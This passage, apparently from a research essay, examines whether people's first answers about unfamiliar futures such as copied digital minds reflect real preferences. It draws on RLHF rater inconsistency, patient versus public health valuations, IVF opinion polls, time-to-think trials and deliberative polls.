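People also find it hard to judge a quantity when they are asked about only one amount. Gregory and colleagues describe a study in which residents of Toronto would pay almost as much to preserve fishing in the lakes of one small area as in every lake in Ontario. According to Ariely and colleagues, people respond much more to quantity when they judge several amounts. If this holds for copies, a group asked about ten copies and another group asked about a thousand may give nearly the same answer, while a person asked about both will distinguish them.

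In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) ran new anchoring experiments and urged caution about striking first results like these, because the risk of a false positive also depends on statistical power and on how many researchers are exploring the same question. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that the new results were "entirely consistent with the original" and that Maniadis and his colleagues had misread them as a failure to replicate. The size of the effect elsewhere is therefore uncertain. But the warning about consistency holds even if the effect is small, as long as some people's orderly answers started from an arbitrary number.

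### The people who rate chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main ways developers train chatbots to behave as people want. People rate or compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the chatbot to score well with that model. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, this method assumes that raters have a preference about each reply, that the rating task captures it, and that combining the ratings recovers the signal when raters disagree. Other researchers had already challenged the last assumption, but Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether the raters had any preferences to combine.

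They sort ratings into four types:

- A non-attitude says nothing about the rater's values, so developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference depends on which considerations happened to stand out, and calls for better questions.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater who misunderstood the task.
- A genuine preference tends to last over time and across wordings, predict what the person does, and fit their related attitudes.

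In one notation, a person's preference on an item is 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means no preference. A single response can't show which of these it is, but Armstrong's rule would at least let a questioner ask again after a week or so.

In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in which one person had rated very similar material twice. In 136 of those pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The chatbot's two replies were not identical in about half of the 136, which gave people a possible reason to rate them differently. But in 44 of the 136, the prompt, reply and model were all the same. One person rated an ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive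 the second.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The 44 cases include only people who had contradicted themselves, so the 57% share of non-attitudes can't be generalized to all chatbot ratings. The researchers also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks or plain facts. Only four of the 44 cases dealt with contested values, and none of them was classified as a non-attitude.

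The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), has no repeated items. In it, 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, and found that 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

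Gaps this large were more common on technical subjects. They appeared in 24% of ratings for the reactor pair and 22% for a pair about finding weaknesses in software, but only 5% for a pair about where bank executives had studied. These figures are weak evidence that unfamiliar subjects produce less stable answers, because people rated both banking questions at about 6 out of 100, which left little room for a 30-point gap. A single researcher also decided which requests were equivalent, and someone who knows reactors might consider disabling an automatic shutdown worse than ignoring an alarm.

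### What the 18.6% measures

The paper's best-known number comes from a different calculation. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They grouped the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and gave each rater a ratio for each theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from a random selection of the rater's scores

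A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, with a score of 50 as the dividing line.

This ratio measures spread across different requests, so it doesn't show whether a rater would repeat an answer. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every request that involves children, while another gives 10 to a question about how a school records grades and 95 to one about winning the trust of children under 12 online. The second rater has made a distinction that most people would endorse, but the first counts as more consistent under the filter. This could partly explain why raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read that gap as evidence that inconsistent raters are more permissive, but some of those raters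 may have judged each request individually. Li and colleagues chose the requests to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater's scores should vary.

The 18.6% figure is doubtful. In the paper's appendix, majority verdicts flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the panels contained only raters with low ratios, and for 11 prompts when they contained only raters with high ratios. The total, 28 prompts or 18.7%, is close to the published figure, but the paper doesn't explain how that figure was calculated. If the published figure is that total, removing inconsistent raters changed only 11.3% of verdicts. Many prompts were also borderline, since Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of them from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

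Developers would have reason to test ratings before training on them even if this number were different. A developer could repeat between 5% and 8% of the items to measure how often people contradict themselves on that task. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that this would add 5% to 10% to the cost.

### How much carries over to digital minds

None of these experiments asked about digital minds, so applying them there is an inference, and some results carry over better than others.

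The fictitious law is the weakest comparison to a question about running a thousand copies of oneself. The law's name gave respondents almost nothing to react to, while the copies question brings to mind freedom, parenthood, crowding and death. Ratings of "Hello" are also a poor comparison, because nobody has much at stake in a greeting. Like the person who rated the reply about Kanye, people answering the copies question probably have several real considerations and no settled way to combine them. The four value-laden cases in PRISM are consistent with this, but four cases are very little evidence.

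The experiments on sounds are more informative because someone who has just heard a sound knows far more about it than anyone knows about living among copies. If an irrelevant number can still affect the price people put on the sound, we should expect irrelevant numbers to affect how many copies people would permit, or how much weight they would give a copy's interests against a human's. Firm prohibitions may be less affected, since someone who would allow no copies at all has no number to adjust. Judgments about which of two wrongs is worse may also be stable, as the ranking of annoyances was.

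Consistency tests are much less useful for detecting that a respondent lacks a concept. A respondent who thinks of the copies as offspring may say no in January and again in June, object under several wordings, and give orderly answers about ten, a hundred and a thousand copies. They would pass every test in this section without having considered that a copy might be the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with the word "helpful". A rater who always takes it to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable, even if the developer meant something else.

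The design that Ariely and colleagues used could be adapted to test whether the first description people read supplies their concept of a copy. A researcher would randomly assign people to a first question that describes copies as either twins or backup files, then ask both groups the same neutral questions about votes, wages and deletion, and repeat those questions a few weeks later. If each group gave orderly answers and the groups still differed after those weeks, the first description had probably supplied the concept. If the groups' answers converged, people may have had a view of their own before the experiment.

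## Answers given before and after living through a change

Repeating a question shows whether people keep their answer, but not whether they would keep it after living through the change it describes. Medical researchers can compare answers given with and without such experience, because they ask both healthy people and patients how bad various conditions are.

Health services need the answers to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which let them compare treatments for different diseases. Brazier (2005) explains in *In the Literature* that the calculation multiplies the years a patient can expect to live by a weight for their state of health, where full health counts as 1 and death as 0. Kahneman (2008) pointed out in a lecture that Britain, like most countries, gets these weights by asking the public, although surveys of patients produce substantially different figures.

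### Conditions that look worse from outside

*Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* compares how patients and the public value life with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel that can open painful channels, called fistulas, near the anus. Researchers gave about 200 patients and 221 members of the public the same descriptions and asked how much life they would give up to spend the rest of it in full health, a method called time trade-off. Someone who would accept seven healthy years in place of ten with the disease gives it a weight of 0.7.

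For severe disease with fistulas, the public's average was 0.59 and the patients' was 0.69. Without fistulas, the averages were 0.65 and 0.73. The two groups hardly differed on the mild forms. Patients were also more likely to say they would give up no time to escape severe disease without fistulas (30%, against 10% of the public). For the mildest form, the shares were 58% of patients and 56% of the public, so a general reluctance among patients to trade away life does not explain the difference.

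Patients with chronic low back pain also gave higher values than the public, according to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*. The difference was 0.069, more than twice the smallest difference that matters clinically for such patients. The paper also cites Peeters and colleagues' meta-analysis of 30 studies, in which patients again gave higher values.

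Treatment decisions can depend on whether patients or the public rate a condition. Ten years with severe Crohn's disease and fistulas are worth 5.9 QALYs using the public's weight and 6.9 using the patients'. A complete cure lasting those ten years would therefore gain 4.1 QALYs using the public's weight but only 3.1 using the patients'. Relying on patients' answers raises the estimated value of keeping them alive but lowers the estimated value of curing them. A value learner that relied on people who had already adapted to a change would have the same problem, because their answers would give it less reason to prevent the change.

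People who don't have a condition also misjudge which parts of it matter. A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which stool passes into a bag. *Patient and healthcare professional perceptions of colostomy‐related problems* describes a survey of 156 surgeons, nurses, trainees and medical students, who picked, from a list of 17, the seven problems they thought most harmed patients' quality of life. About 80% picked how often the bag needs changing, and only 30% picked the consistency of the stool. A score that researchers had developed from patients' own answers includes stool consistency among its seven problems but not how often the bag needs changing. When the professionals then ranked the patients' responses to those seven problems, about half of the professionals matched the patients' ranking poorly.

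The public makes a similar mistake when it underestimates how much anxiety or depression reduces people's enjoyment of life, compared with physical problems. In the experiments on unpleasant sounds, people's rankings of annoyances stayed the same even when their prices were arbitrary. That result is hopeful, but people can rank things consistently and still be wrong about what it would be like to live with them.

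### Why patients and the public disagree

Koch (2005), in *In the Literature*, discusses attempts to explain the gap in two papers, one by Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson and the other by Menzel and colleagues. Many of their arguments reappear in *Whom should we ask?*, a systematic review of the debate over whose valuations are most accurate.

Some of the explanations attribute the difference in answers to mistakes by healthy people. A description of paraplegia mentions walking and pain, so healthy people think about those and forget the conversations, meals and music that paraplegia does not affect. They may also imagine the first weeks after the injury instead of an ordinary day five years later. And they overlook subtler changes, such as a person with multiple sclerosis finding that small daily frustrations no longer bother her.

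Other possible explanations are that patients come to think of health differently, or learn to want only what they can still get. If so, they are less clearly the better judges. If someone with paraplegia who once loved climbing is content because she has stopped wanting to climb, a healthy climber who dreads paraplegia has not made a factual error about her.

The gap could also come partly from how people use the scale. Suppose a healthy person rates paraplegia at 40 out of 100, while a patient who has spent months on a ward among people with worse injuries rates it at 70. They might agree about what daily life is like and disagree only about how bad a life has to be to deserve a 40. The experiments in *It must be awful for them* support part of this, since raters' own health affected how they distinguished between milder and more severe conditions. Scale use explains the Crohn's results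 less well, because a year of life is the same length for both groups, although patients may value their remaining time more.

Circumstances that a short description leaves out can also matter. *Health systems and quality of life*, a South African survey of about 200 people with spinal cord injury, found that 56% were satisfied with their quality of life overall and 72% with themselves. Among those with private health insurance, 64% were satisfied overall, compared with 52% of those who relied on public care. A healthy person imagining a spinal injury would also have to guess what wheelchair, housing and insurance they would have.

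Patients can also be too optimistic about their own future. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* followed people with spinal cord injury through three interviews. At the first interview, the 44 people in this comparison expected their health rating to rise by 0.16 by the third, on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose by 0.06, which could have been chance. At the second interview they expected a further gain of 0.08, but their ratings then fell slightly. Looking back, they thought they had improved over that period. They may have believed in a steady recovery that wasn't happening, or they may have felt better but judged themselves by a higher standard. Either way, a value learner could not correct people's forecasts by assuming that life after a change always turns out better than they expect.

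These forecasts matter most when people put them in writing. In an advance directive, people say which treatments they would accept if they became gravely ill and could no longer speak for themselves. If illness generally makes people less willing to give up time, as it may have done for the Crohn's patients, some of them would want treatment they had refused while healthy. But the Crohn's study compared different people at one time. To find out how often treatment wishes change, researchers would have to interview the same people before and after they fell ill, and they could not interview patients who had lost the ability to speak.

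### Test-tube babies

In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, is a rare case of a once-strange technology with polls from before and after its arrival. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* cites a 1969 Harris poll in which a majority of Americans thought that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born on 25 July 1978. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003) reports that Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults within two weeks of her birth, and 60% favoured the procedure. A little over half said they would use it themselves if they wanted a child and could not otherwise have one.

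Reason describes public opinion of IVF as turning quickly from horror to approval. In *Happy Birthday Louise*, the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, says Louise Brown's birth brought joy and hope from the start, and accuses some people of rewriting history now that the public opposes cloning and designer babies. Both accounts could be true, since Reason's begins in 1969 and the Center's begins with the birth in 1978.

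The two polls are hard to compare because they asked different things. The 1969 result concerned God's will, while Gallup asked about a married couple who could not otherwise have a child. Such wording had a large effect in a Harris survey of 1,501 American women, also from August 1978, which appears in the appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). In that survey, 52% of the women approved of the procedure, but 85% said it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children. The women answered both questions in one interview, so new knowledge about IVF cannot explain the 33-point gap. In the same appendix, the sociologist Bernard Barber testified that before the birth, concern about IVF had been limited to small, well-informed elites. Many of the answers in 1969 may therefore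 have been non-attitudes.

Gallup also asked people who had heard of the birth to explain the procedure. Of those who could, 75% favoured it, compared with 53% of those who couldn't. The ethics board concluded that knowledge led to acceptance, but the poll cannot show that an explanation would have changed anyone's mind. People with a college education were about three times as likely to explain the procedure correctly as those who had left after grade school, and more educated people also tended to be younger, richer and less wary of IVF in general.

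The board advised HEW, then the American health department, on whether to fund IVF research. It heard 179 witnesses at 11 public hearings and received more than 2,000 letters and postcards. Many people did not distinguish fertilizing eggs in a laboratory for research from placing an embryo in a woman's womb. At the hearings, board members could often find out which one a witness meant by asking, but they could not do this with the letters. A value learner that asks only one question would have the same problem.

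### Twenty years of Australian polls

Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues (2003), in *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, reviewed 14 national polls of about 1,000 people each. The polls began in 1981, after Australia had already produced its own IVF pregnancies, and 77% of respondents approved of IVF for infertile married couples that year. Approval dropped by eight points the next year, possibly because of bad publicity about discarded embryos, before climbing to 86% in 2001. Opinion on some related practices moved much further:

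| Practice | Earlier approval | Later approval |
|---|---|---|
| Giving spare embryos to other couples | 45% (1982) | 65% (1993) |
| Donor sperm for single women | 18% (1993) | 38% (2000) |
| Donor sperm for lesbian women | 7% (1993) | 31% (2000) |
| Surrogacy, with no mention of payment in 1982 and paid in 1993 | 32% (1982) | 30% (1993) |
| Surrogacy, with no mention of payment in 1982 and unpaid in 1993 | 32% (1982) | 53% (1993) |

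Acceptance of paid surrogacy does not appear to have risen between 1982 and 1993, but we can't tell whether it held steady or fell, because the 1982 question didn't distinguish paid from unpaid surrogacy. It asked only whether a woman should be allowed to carry another couple's baby and hand it over after the birth. By 1993 the pollsters were asking separately about commercial and altruistic surrogacy, and approval differed by 23 points. Support for paid surrogacy did not change if most people in 1982 pictured a paid contract, but if most pictured a sister helping a sister, support for unpaid surrogacy rose and support for paid surrogacy may have fallen.

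Opinion about discarding embryos is a better example of acceptance failing to rise. In the 1978 Harris survey, 45% of women would have let doctors fertilize several eggs and discard all but one, and 40% would not. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that in May 2024, 49% of American adults called it moral to destroy frozen embryos created by IVF and 43% disagreed. If we leave out the undecided, 53% were in favour both times. The surveys used different questions, and the first one included only women, so the exact match is a coincidence. Still, the public was about as divided over discarding embryos as it had been 46 years earlier, even though 82% of Americans in 2024 considered IVF itself morally acceptable.

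### Whether people buy what they say they will buy

Someone who says they would use IVF is also predicting their own behaviour. Marketing researchers can check predictions like this by asking people what they intend to buy and contacting them later. In a Duke University dissertation, Alexander (2008) compared really new products, which differ substantially from anything on sale, with incrementally new ones, which improve on something familiar.

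In three field studies, people were less likely to form a long-term intention to buy a really new product than an incrementally new one. Those who did were also less likely to carry it out, and this difference grew with time. The difference seems to arise because people think less concretely about when and how they would buy and use really new products. They are also worse at predicting how they will use such a product at first. Other reasons for abandoning a purchase, such as losing a job or finding the price too high, apply to familiar products as well.

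Saying yes to something unfamiliar therefore predicts behaviour less well than saying yes to something familiar, even when the stakes are low and people can see the product in a shop. But people who don't buy may still want the product and keep putting off learning to use it, so not buying doesn't necessarily mean they never wanted it.

### Mistake, new values or resignation

When people's answers differ before and after a change, it is reasonable to treat the later one as correct if the earlier one was mistaken about what life would be like. It is less reasonable if the change altered their values, as L. A. Paul says transformative experiences do, and less reasonable still if people have merely accepted something they cannot escape. The same problem arose with Armstrong's rich man, when what he would want once poor differed from what he now expected to want.

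Researchers could check whether a person's first rating was mistaken by also asking for predictions that can be tested later. Before an operation, a patient might predict how often she will leave the house, how much time she will spend managing her stoma bag, and how she will feel on an ordinary afternoon. If the predictions are badly wrong and her overall rating changes accordingly, the first rating probably rested on those errors. If she predicted her days accurately but now minds them much less, her values or standards are more likely to have changed. A new outlook should also affect choices unrelated to her illness, such as how she divides her time between work and family.

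Resignation is easiest to detect when people are offered a way out of their condition. The Crohn's study asked patients to imagine one, and about 70% would have given up some of their life to escape severe disease without fistulas. They rated it less harshly than the public did, but most still wanted to be well. Patients whose colostomies are later reversed would provide a stronger test, since they no longer have a reason to make the best of living with one. If they still rated life with a colostomy as highly as current patients do, resignation would be an unlikely explanation. If their ratings fell to the public's level, they might have overstated how good life was at the time, or they might now remember it as worse than it was.

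Faulty memory is a serious problem when comparing people's views before and after a change. *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life* compared what about 125 women treated for breast cancer remembered with what they had reported at the time. On seven of ten scales, the women remembered their earlier quality of life as worse than they had reported. Their average score for carrying out daily roles was 72 out of 100 at the time and 41 in recollection. *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* found that hernia and gall bladder patients also overestimated how much they had improved since surgery. But in *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures*, people who had had a hip or knee replaced recalled their earlier health almost as they had first described it. Researchers who want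 to know what people thought before a change should ask them beforehand, because people who later say they were wrong are relying on their memory of what they used to think.

The shifts in the IVF polls probably reflect both corrected mistakes and changed values. In 1978, 63% of American women wanted to prohibit the procedure until further testing had shown its effect on birth defects. That was a factual worry, and the children born through IVF since then have supplied evidence that nobody had in 1978. New evidence is less likely to explain the sharp rise in Australian support for giving donor sperm to lesbian women, because people had little left to learn about donor sperm by 1993. More likely, they changed their minds about who should be a parent, although some may have done so after meeting such families and finding their fears unfounded. Resignation to established practice explains little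 of these shifts, because discarding embryos became as routine as IVF itself and about as many people object to it now as in 1978.

### Changes that left people countable

In nearly all these cases, people already had the concepts they needed. Healthy people who misjudge life with a colostomy already understand bodies, colostomy bags and bad days. A baby born after IVF has one body, one birthday and, in the simple case, the same two parents it would have had otherwise. People still misjudged these things or changed their minds, so their first answers about digital minds, which fit familiar concepts less well, are probably less reliable than these comparisons suggest.

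Surrogacy did separate parts of motherhood that usually go together, because the woman who gives birth need not be the genetic mother or the one who raises the child. The surrogacy polls are also the hardest to interpret, because the pollsters had to change the question. Copying people would separate far more, and it would also make it harder to compare answers from before and after the change. To learn what people think after being copied, a researcher would have to survey the copies. If a thousand copies of one volunteer all reported that they were glad to exist, the researcher would need to decide whether to count that as a thousand favourable answers or as one.

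## Trials that gave people more time, information or discussion

Patients learn what a condition is like by living with it, but nobody can try out a society of copied people before voting on it. A questioner who wants more than a first reaction can only offer substitutes for experience, such as a night to think, a briefing from experts or a discussion with strangers. Economists, political scientists and, more recently, AI researchers have compared the answers people give with and without such help.

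Researchers need a standard for what makes an answer better before they can say that extra time, information or discussion improved it. An answer might count as better if the person still gives it months later, if it fits better with their other answers, if it more accurately predicts what they go on to do, or if they stand by it after looking back on how they reached it. An answer can improve in one of these ways and get worse in another. For example, someone who has talked themselves into a neat theory about copies will be more consistent than before, but may never act on the theory.

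Quick answers about familiar things already do well on some of these measures. Cook, Jeuland and colleagues (2011), in *Giving stated preference respondents “time to think”*, mention a study in Bangladesh that asked people what they would pay for protection against floods. When researchers contacted them six months later, 80% said they would answer the same way. In Kerala, India, a survey predicted fairly well which households would connect to a new water supply that became available soon afterwards. Longer questioning is more likely to be worthwhile when the subject is new to people.

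### A night to think

Economists often value things that have no market price by asking people how much they would pay for them, a method called contingent valuation. The interviewer usually describes the thing and takes the answer in one visit. In a trial published in 1992, Dale Whittington and colleagues gave half of their respondents in Anambra State, Nigeria, a day to think. Interviewers described public water taps and private connections, then came back the next day for the answers. Respondents given the extra day were willing to pay about 37% less for public taps and 32% less for private connections than people who had to answer on the spot.

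Cook and colleagues combined four later trials on improved cholera and typhoid vaccines, which were not yet on sale. The trials took place in India, Bangladesh, Mozambique and Vietnam, and each had between 400 and 991 respondents. After a night's thought, people would pay on average 41% less for their own vaccine and 28% less for the whole household. The 41% includes one estimated drop of 105%, which is possible only because one vaccine's estimated value in the statistical model was negative. Without that estimate, the average drop is 36%. Many of the individual differences could have been chance, but time to think had a significant effect in every model that also took account of things like income and education.

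Surveys of this kind tend to overstate what people would really pay, so Cook and colleagues suspect that having a night to think removed some of the exaggeration. They could not check this because there was no vaccine to sell, so the lower figure is not necessarily better.

People given time to think were somewhat more consistent. In Vietnam, people chose repeatedly between a cholera vaccine, a typhoid vaccine and neither. Of those who chose immediately, 11% (22 people) contradicted themselves at least once, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, compared with 7% (14 people) of those who had overnight to decide. The difference was barely significant, even on a one-sided test for improvement. People who had chosen immediately also made fewer such errors when they could revise their choices overnight. In Kolkata, 86% of those with time to think were very certain whether they would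 buy the cholera vaccine, compared with 68% of the others, but there was no such difference for the typhoid vaccine.

A trial of sanitation services in the Philippines had a more promising result. Interviewers started the bidding at different prices, and people who heard a higher starting price offered more, much as the students did in the experiments on unpleasant sounds. But the starting price made no difference among people who had a night to think. If that held generally, time to think would remove one of the most troubling sources of arbitrary answers, but this is only one trial.

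Thinking may not be what changes the answers. Across the four vaccine trials, half of the people with a night to think spent 20 minutes or less on the question, and those who thought for longer did not give detectably different answers from those who thought briefly. More than two-thirds talked to their spouse, but discussion seemed, if anything, to raise the amount people would pay. The drop in that amount was generally larger among those who had talked to nobody.

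Cook and colleagues list seven explanations. The simplest is that a stranger has spent up to half an hour in someone's home describing a vaccine, and it is easier to say no once the stranger has left. If that is right, a night's delay would work well against answers given out of politeness. It would do little for a respondent who thinks of copies as offspring, because that view would probably be the same the next morning.

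The evidence that the effect is general is also weaker than the number of countries suggests. A trial of sanitation in Ghana found no robust drop. Whittington took part in that trial and in those in Nigeria, the Philippines and the four vaccine countries, so most of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Some independent evidence does support the effect. Henrik Svedsater, for example, gave some of 111 students in London a week to consider a donation to an environmental programme, and they offered less and were more certain.

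### When the offer became real

Only a comparison with behaviour can show whether the later answer is more accurate. Tilley, Logar and Günther made that comparison in villages near Durban, South Africa, in *The effect of giving respondents time to think in a choice experiment* (2016). The municipality had installed toilets that separate urine from faeces, but many people disliked them or didn't use them. The researchers planned to pay households to carry the urine to a collection point, 20 litres at a time. They first asked 803 people to choose between versions of the scheme shown on picture cards, and 177 of them kept the cards for a day.

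Having a day to think made people consider more of the information on the cards. They were less likely to accept a scheme with a longer walk, while walking time had no significant average effect on the choices of people who answered at once. The researchers suggest that carrying shopping home in the midday sun might have reminded people what a heavy load feels like.

From these choices, the researchers estimated that the average payment people would need for a 30-minute walk, with cash paid weekly, was 1.71 rand for those who had answered immediately and 0.24 rand for those who had taken a day. Then they ran the scheme in one of the communities, where the walk was usually shorter. Nobody took part for 5 rand. At 10 rand, 48% of the 145 households made at least one delivery, and 74% did at 20 rand.

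Both groups had therefore been far too optimistic, and the group with more time had been further off. The gap between 1.71 and 0.24 could be due to chance, but for a five-minute walk the groups differed significantly in the same direction. For that walk, the estimate for people who had taken a day was below zero, which implies that they would have paid to carry urine. The comparison with behaviour is imperfect because the 5-rand offer lasted a month and the other two lasted four months each. But that cannot explain why people who had seemed willing to do the work for a fraction of a rand all ignored the 5-rand offer.

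Having a day to think made people's choices more sensible in one respect, but it did not make them better predictions. It also made people keener on what the interviewer had proposed, the opposite of the effect in the vaccine trials, so a value learner could not correct quick answers by reducing everyone's stated enthusiasm by 40%.

### Briefings and workshops

In *Contingent Valuation: Environmental Polling or Preference Engine?*, MacMillan, Hanley and Lienhoop (2006) ask whether the method measures preferences or helps to produce them. MacMillan and other colleagues had earlier tried a design they called the market stall. A group meets for about an hour to hear about an environmental project and question a moderator, then each person privately writes down what they would pay. Over the next week they talk to their families and look at their budgets, then meet again to give a second answer.

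In a study of wild goose conservation, people interviewed alone offered between two and four times as much as people in the "market stall" discussion groups. Over a third of the group members changed their answer during the week, and they ended up less certain than the people interviewed alone. Vaccine respondents who had time to think were, if anything, more certain. Losing confidence is not always a bad sign, because a person who has just noticed that they don't know how to count copies ought to be less certain than one who hasn't.

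Lienhoop and MacMillan compared ordinary interviews with the market stall method for valuing a wilderness area. They thought time pressure and low motivation kept people in ordinary interviews from considering their preferences carefully. More people answered the payment question in the market stall groups, and their income and other circumstances better explained the amounts they offered. This is a kind of consistency, since we would expect richer people to offer more, but it doesn't show whether anyone understood what wilderness is for.

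Cold-water coral is a closer match to an unfamiliar future. The largest known concentration lies off Norway, deeper than people normally dive, and scientists discovered most of it recently. Many Norwegians had never heard of it, according to *Willingness to pay for unfamiliar public goods*, by Aanesen, Armstrong and colleagues. Researchers held workshops where people watched a presentation about the coral before choosing between plans to protect it. Sandorf, Aanesen and Navrud (2016, *Valuing unfamiliar and complex environmental goods*) then showed the same presentation on video to members of an internet panel.

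This time the people in the workshops would pay more. Part of the gap arose because many panel members chose to leave protection as it was. They were more likely to do so if they had rushed through the questions or thought the survey would have no effect. A value learner might read their choices as indifference to coral, though some of them probably just didn't care about the survey. But the workshop figures may be too high, since people in a room with the presenters could have felt they ought to care. Together, the goose and coral studies give no reason to expect a richer setting to push values up or down, and neither could compare the answers with real payments.

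Researchers also gave people a quiz on the coral. Sandorf (2016), in *Valuing Unfamiliar and Complex Ecosystem Services*, reports that those who scored above average were significantly less likely to consider the cost when choosing a plan. They were more likely to consider the plans' other features, but this difference was significant for only one feature. So better-informed people may give a higher figure partly because they ignore the cost.

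In a field experiment, LaRiviere, Czajkowski and colleagues (2014), in *The value of familiarity*, told some people how accurately they had answered a quiz about a public good before asking what they would pay for it. Among well-informed people, this feedback raised the amount by between $85 and $129, although it gave them no new information about the good. Perhaps they felt entitled to a stronger opinion. A teacher who praises students for understanding digital minds might likewise unintentionally make them care more about digital minds.

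### Imagining a product before it exists

Marketing researchers have a commercial reason to help people picture products that are not yet on sale. Steve Hoeffler wrote in 2003 about two aids for judging really new products, mental simulation (imagining oneself using the product) and analogy (comparing it with something familiar). Glen Urban, Bruce Weinberg and John Hauser had gone further in 1996 by placing people in a multimedia version of a future car market. Participants could look for information about an electric car, much as a real buyer would, before saying whether they would buy it.

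Such methods can supply some of the experience that a one-line question leaves out. Someone could spend an afternoon in a simulated office where a copy of them has taken the better desk, and might mind more than they expected. Analogy is riskier because people who compare a copy to a backup file, for example, may never have an experience that corrects them. A driver who thinks of an electric car as a petrol car with a different tank will misjudge how long it takes to recharge, but will discover the error within days of buying one.

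The designer also has to decide what the simulated future contains. A car company can make reasonable guesses about petrol prices and charging points. A designer simulating a future with copies would have to decide whether the copy at the next desk has a salary, a vote and the legal right to refuse its work, which are the things the questioner wanted to ask about.

### Deliberative polls and value forums

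In a deliberative poll, researchers recruit a sample that represents the population, send everyone balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for small-group discussions and sessions with experts. Participants answer the same questions at the start and end. The best versions also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate, so that researchers don't mistake the effects of news events during the study for effects of discussion.

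Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several of these trials on AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one about chatbots. In October 2025, for *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions in areas such as work, health care and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 people.

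A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion they were open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get approval before finalising an action. These conditions are more useful to a designer than a yes or no because they specify what would change people's minds. The announcement doesn't give the size of any shift in opinion. The lab ran the forum with companies that develop or use such agents, though outside academics and civil society groups checked the briefing for balance.

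People could think about this subject using concepts they already had. An agent that books a flight is like an assistant with a company credit card, and everybody understands why an assistant should ask before spending. A poll on copies would also need a briefing, but "balanced" would be harder to define, because even if two advocates each had ten minutes, somebody would still have to decide whether the materials call the copies "they" or "you".

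Organisers could use deliberative polls to test how much people's final views depend on the particular conversation they have. If people are assigned to small groups at random, the groups should start with a similar mix of views. Any group that ends up further from the others than chance would explain was presumably affected by who was in it. The same briefing would have influenced every group, so agreement between them would not show that a different briefing would have produced the same views.

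Ralph Keeney and two colleagues used a more structured kind of discussion in *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* (1990). They held two "public value forums" on long-term energy policy in West Germany. Participants judged the policies both intuitively and through a formal procedure that combined their own values with experts' assessments of the facts. Procedures of this type usually add up a policy's weighted scores on several objectives, much as Armstrong's method adds up partial preferences.

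Participants' intuitive answers conflicted substantially with their formal ones. They were eager to resolve the conflicts, and as they did so, they moved towards more moderate policies. Keeney and colleagues say that participants felt comfortable with the procedure, which is some evidence that participants endorsed it.

An invented example shows how this might go with copies. Someone's intuition is to forbid them. Asked about the parts separately, she gives freedom a weight of 0.5, fair elections 0.3 and decent wages 0.2, and scores three policies from 0 to 100:

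| Policy | Freedom | Elections | Wages | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit any number of copies | 80 | 10 | 40 | 51 |
| Forbid copies | 20 | 90 | 60 | 49 |
| Permit ten copies that share one vote | 50 | 85 | 55 | 61.5 |

The formal procedure narrowly contradicts her intuition. The third policy scores well above the other two, and she may be relieved to find a policy she can accept on either method. But she gave the shared vote 85 for fairness because she thinks of the copies as one person. If each copy is a separate person, ten people have each lost most of a vote, and the fairness score might be 15, lowering the total to 40.5. The compromise settled the conflict between her two answers, but the question of how to count people never came up.

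Value forums are also slow and expensive. Keeney and colleagues thought they might mainly suit small groups of opinion leaders and representatives of interested parties, rather than large samples of the public. A value learner that relied on them would then learn the considered values of people who already have influence.

### Reflection with a language model

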